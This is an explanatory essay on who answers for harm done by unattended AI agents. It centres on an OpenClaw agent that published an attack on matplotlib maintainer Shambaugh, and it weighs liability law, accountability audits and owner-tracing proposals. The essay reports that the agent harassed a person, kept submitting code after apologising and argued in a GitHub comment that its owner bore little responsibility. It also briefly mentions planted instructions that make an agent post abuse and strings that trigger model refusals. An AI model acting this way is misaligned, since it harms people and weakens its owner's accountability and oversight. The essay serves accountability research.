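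European data protection law is stricter on private owners. It also exempts purely personal activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover publishing information about people on an openly accessible website. An owner in the EU whose agent researched a maintainer and posted the results could therefore owe compensation under the current rules, including for non-financial harm. The owner could argue that the post was journalism or comment, which national laws protect to varying degrees.

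Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host loses its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly to remove it. A report of a defamatory comment could therefore make GitHub liable in the EU, even if nobody ever identified the agent's owner. Under US law, GitHub could ignore the report.

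## Why blame is hard to place and how an agent could be traced to its owner

Someone harmed by an unattended agent has to work out who is responsible for it and identify that person. Solving one problem may not help with the other, and a strong legal claim is little use if nobody can find the owner. Wikipedia's editors learned within days that TomWikiAssist belonged to Bryan Jacobs, but that didn't settle how much of the trouble was his fault. The matplotlib agent's owner explained in detail how they had run it but never gave a name.

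### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems, according to *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026). The other barriers are dismissing harm as the result of a bug, blaming a convenient target, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

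*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise project materials and send an update. The agent sends confidential information to the wrong group. The fault could lie in the vague request, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the files, or the settings that let the agent send them.

Several parties contributed to the attack on Shambaugh, including the developers who wrote OpenClaw's template, the companies that trained the models, and whoever added "Don't stand down" to SOUL.md.

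A responsibility gap arises when a machine does something that no person intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody seems to be at fault, and the machine can't understand blame or suffer a penalty. Jin and colleagues treat this as the same problem as many hands, but the two need different remedies. The task with many hands is to divide the blame, while a gap leaves no blame to divide, so a society has to decide who should pay anyway.

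The matplotlib case is mostly a problem of many hands. The owner may not have foreseen a personal attack, but anyone who tells an agent to blog about its dealings with other people could predict that a post would eventually treat somebody badly. The flood of iMessages from Chris Boyd's agent comes closer to a responsibility gap, if a software fault caused the flood.

### Twenty questions about OpenClaw

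Nguyen and colleagues use a standard definition of accountability, under which a person must explain their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. They argue that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody is available to be held accountable in this way, and that no amount of effort will help unless the arrangement changes. They call this "constitutive" unaccountability.

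They drew up a list of 20 such conditions, in nine categories, from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews they had conducted with engineers, lawyers and researchers for a broader project on AI. Each condition comes with a question an auditor could ask about a particular system, such as whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes. They found 17 of the 20 conditions at OpenClaw.

| Category | What it means | Found | Evidence given |
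|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | so many people and companies take part that nobody owns the result | 4 of 4 | hundreds of contributors; a licence that disclaims liability |
| Sanction incapacity | nobody can sue or punish the program | 3 of 3 | the agent is only software |
| Regulatory gap | the law is unclear, or people don't engage with the standards | 2 of 2 | lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers such agents |
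| Systemic ambiguity | nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source | 2 of 2 | the owner never had to register the agent |
| Moral incapacity | the system can't understand or learn from consequences | 1 of 1 | the agent apologised, then went on sending code elsewhere |
| Temporal rationalization | the system acts or changes faster than people can supervise | 2 of 2 | the attack appeared before anyone could step in |
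| Accountability displacement | people shift blame, defer to the system or treat it as a person | 3 of 4 | the agent had a human-looking identity |
| Ideological rationalization | people present AI as impossible to govern | 0 of 1 | no public evidence |
| Economic-driven prioritization | profit and speed come first | 0 of 1 | no ordinary commercial pressure |

These findings rest on three public sources: OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account, and an academic analysis of the software's security. Nguyen and colleagues did not interview the matplotlib agent's owner or OpenClaw's developers. They describe the other three conditions as "not detected" instead of "absent", and acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the number of conditions they detected.

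They didn't apply the questions to any other system, so it's hard to tell whether 17 is a lot. Few people conclude that nobody is to blame for spam, yet an ordinary spam program would probably meet many of the same conditions, since nobody can jail it, it works faster than anyone can supervise, and its sender is hard to find.

The paper's appendix sorts the conditions by whether anything could remove them, and finds only three that no arrangement could. These are that the agent isn't a legal person, isn't a natural person, and can't understand consequences. They prevent the agent from answering for the harm, but its owner still could. A fourth condition, unclear law, is beyond remedy only where no applicable law exists. For the other 16, the appendix proposes existing measures or new arrangements, though it predicts that people who benefit from the current arrangements will resist.

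The paper also stresses that the agent was the only visible actor, with a constructed human persona, while the owner stayed out of sight. The persona was less convincing than this suggests. A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signs as Giovanni traced the profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The agent's own website also showed that it was an AI. More importantly, until the owner came forward, anyone with a complaint could address it only to the agent. This lasted six days, not the "over a week" given in the paper.

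### Does the owner simply answer for it?

Many people think that whoever leaves an agent running is responsible for what it does. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, wrote that AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can, so any blame falls on the human. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about dogs, saying that if one bites you, you sue the owner.

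An agent is more like a dog than a typewriter, because it can do things its owner neither ordered nor wanted. People still expect a dog's owner to answer for a bite, because the owner chose to keep the dog and controls where it goes. An agent's owner also chose to run it and decides what it can reach, and the victim had no say in either choice. Jin and colleagues call a related problem "asymmetric consent", in which one person connects an agent to a shared space and exposes everyone else there to it.

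An agent's owner can be responsible for dealing with the harm it causes without deserving all the blame. Suppose a stranger plants hidden instructions that make an agent post abuse. The owner may have taken reasonable care, but is still the person best placed to switch the agent off, delete the post and explain what happened, and owes the victim that much whoever else was at fault.

How much blame the owner deserves beyond that depends on what they told the agent to do and what they could have foreseen. The framework's developers and the model's makers may deserve some too. Blame is hard to divide among so many contributors, but a victim shouldn't have to wait for that before somebody takes the post down. Victims get less help from the law, which usually requires them to prove that the owner was careless.

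### The agent's defence of its owner

The matplotlib agent's account argued against holding owners responsible in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduced. It compared the owner to a boss and claimed that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

Taken literally, the sentence is backwards. A boss who urged restraint in advance did something to prevent the harm, so a boss who spoke up only afterwards is more to blame. The sentence makes better sense if "responsibility" means the care the boss took. Correction afterwards does count for less than restraint beforehand, but that point counts against this owner. The personality file urged little more restraint than "Don't be an asshole", and the correction was a remark about acting more professionally.

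Late correction can still prevent a repeat, and it can limit the damage if the harm is continuing, as it was while the attack stayed online.

The comment also claimed, wrongly in OpenClaw's case, that an owner can do little more than add a note to the agent's prompt, whereas an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate. An OpenClaw owner can take away tools, require approval for commands, change the model, or shut the agent down. This owner eventually shut the agent down and deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). If owners had no good way to correct an agent, they would need to take more care before starting one.

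Nguyen and colleagues looked for public evidence of people arguing that such systems are too complex to govern and found none. The agent's comment comes close to that argument, though a language model presumably wrote it.

### What stayed hidden in the matplotlib case

Shambaugh found a few clues to the owner's location and background but kept them to himself, because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. The owner gave the public an explanation in a statement, but nobody could question the owner in person or impose any consequence.

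Several companies held other information about the owner. GitHub would have had an email address for the account and probably a record of where it connected from. The company that rented out the server presumably had payment details. Each model provider saw only some of the agent's activity. A court could order these companies to identify a customer, but American courts usually first require evidence that the claim has some merit, to protect anonymous speakers.

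Knowing the owner's name would not have explained why the agent attacked. Jin and colleagues use "traceability" for the ability to reconstruct what an agent did. They propose a structured record that links each instruction from the user to the files, memories and tool calls that followed. Such a record could have shown whether the owner ordered the attack. But it would have been on the owner's machine, where the owner could edit it. Deleting the machine probably destroyed whatever transcripts it held, unless the owner had kept a copy.

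In his third post, Shambaugh called for rules on AI agent identification, operator liability and ownership tracing, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. The several proposals for doing this differ in who has to act and how much they would reduce privacy.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a credential that marks an account or a message as an agent's. Stronger versions also tie the agent to the person responsible for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began exploring such identifiers in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to log the agent's actions so that nobody can tamper with the record or deny having authorised them.

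Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST had released a summary of them by November, but its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still carried a request for comments.

This work won't help volunteer maintainers soon, because it focuses on agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which is how a maintainer would see any stranger's agent. They say later stages could cover agents that belong to individuals.

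NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later blog post, explains why agents run by individuals are harder to trace. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to whoever operates it. But people often give an agent their own passwords, and a website may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is exploring credentials that tie an agent to a user, but this work is at an early stage. The post also warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, so a log showing that an owner approved an action would not prove that they had read the request.

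The matplotlib agent's owner had done half of what NIST recommends. The agent had its own accounts, but nothing publicly tied them to a person. Labeling the accounts as an agent's would have added little, because Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with one. A link to the owner could have let him, or GitHub on his behalf, contact that person on the first day.

OpenClaw's developers would have to build the identifier in, and platforms would have to require it, because owners can modify open-source software to remove it. How much privacy owners lose depends on who can look them up. If anyone can, even owners whose agents have bothered nobody lose their anonymity. They lose much less if strangers see only a pseudonym and a way to send a message. That would have been enough for Shambaugh's first request, which was for the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

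### Registering owners

A register of owners could work like car number plates, where anyone can see the number but only an authority can look up the name. Legislators would have to create it, and platforms would have to refuse unregistered agents. If the matplotlib owner had registered, a court could have identified them without piecing together records from several companies. But OpenClaw is free to download, and someone planning to harass people certainly wouldn't register. The matplotlib owner might not have either, since they stayed anonymous even while apologising.

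Registration would threaten anonymous speech more than number plates do, because agents publish text. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets. Someone who uses an agent to run a blog criticising their government has the same reason as a leafleteer to withhold their name, and a register could expose them if it leaked or the government searched it. A narrower rule could cover only unattended agents that publish or contact strangers, but it might still apply to the critic's blog.

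Anonymity also protects abusers. A reader signing as Miss Kitty commented on Shambaugh's fourth post that a stalker had programmed 300 bots to harass her with her personal information, and that she had to delete a social media page. Her story is unconfirmed. A register might help someone in her position identify the stalker, but if she ran an agent herself, a leak from the register could help the stalker find her.

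### Signed web requests

Signed requests let a website check who sent a request without trusting the label that the visitor supplies. The agent's software uses a private key to sign parts of each request, such as the web address and the time. The website looks up the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody with the private key signed the request, and nobody has altered the signed parts since. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a method for this called HTTP Message Signatures in 2024.

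Framework developers would have to add signing, and websites would have to check the signatures. Website operators who now see an OpenClaw agent as an ordinary browser could then recognise and limit it. Signing would have changed almost nothing in the matplotlib case, because the agent posted through a logged-in GitHub account and GitHub already knew which account was responsible. Signatures can show that two requests used the same key, but not who owns it.

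If an agent used the same key everywhere, websites could combine their records to track it from site to site. A separate key for each site would prevent this, but site operators could then no longer check how the agent had behaved elsewhere.

### What platforms could require

On paper, GitHub's terms of service already establish who is responsible for an agent, because they require a human to create each account and make that person alone responsible for what happens under it. They do not permit accounts registered by bots, according to a copy of the May 2026 wording kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such terms.

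GitHub's corporate terms define a "machine account" as one used only for automated tasks. An individual human has to register it, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. An older copy of GitHub's standard terms contains the same provision. If the owner of the agent in the matplotlib case created its account, they had probably accepted responsibility for it before it sent any code. If the agent registered itself, the account violated the terms. The public record doesn't show which happened.

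The rules do much less to help anyone find the owner. The older copy makes a real name optional for most personal accounts. The required email address could be one that the agent reads, in which case a complaint would reach the agent instead of a person.

A platform could require a contact address that a person has confirmed, for example by touching a security key, without asking for that person's name. It could forward complaints to that address and suspend the account if no human replied within two days. It could also preserve the records of a disputed account, as Shambaugh asked GitHub to do.

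With a two-day limit, GitHub could have suspended the matplotlib agent about four days before its owner came forward, which would have stopped the agent from sending code to other projects. GitHub could also have removed the attack on the agent's blog, because the blog's web address shows that GitHub hosted it. GitHub might not have needed new rules, since archived copies of its acceptable use policies ban defamatory content (2021) and excessive automated bulk activity (2020), though the current wording may differ.

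The main drawback is that people could use complaints to silence accounts they dislike. A human contributor who writes like a chatbot could lose their account because they were on holiday for a week and didn't reply. A platform could reduce this risk by having a person check the complaint before suspending the account, which takes staff time, and by restoring the account as soon as its owner replies.

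### Identification without the model provider

The provider of a hosted model often knows a lot about an agent's owner. It may have the owner's payment details. It also receives the agent's prompts, so it could search its records for the request that produced a hostile post. But a victim would first have to know which company to ask, which is hard when the owner uses several providers.

When a model is self-hosted, its developer never sees the requests and so cannot use them to trace an agent to its owner. The developer could have the software add a hidden mark to the text it generates, but an owner could remove the code that does this. Even a perfect mark would identify only the model, not the person running it.

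Defences aimed at one model have a similar weakness, because an owner can get past them by switching to another company's model. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research his case, they often broke off, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two readers suggested that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string that makes Claude refuse to continue, the kind that Wikipedia editors used against TomWikiAssist.

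An agent has to log in to GitHub before it can comment or open a pull request, so GitHub's account rules work whatever model the agent uses. But those rules apply only on GitHub. Similarly, after Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, the agent went on writing on its own blog. If the matplotlib agent's blog had been on a rented server, GitHub could have removed the comment that linked to the attack, but Shambaugh would have had to ask the server company to remove the attack itself. If the blog had been on a computer in the owner's home, Shambaugh would have had to go to the owner's internet provider, which would probably have asked for a court order.
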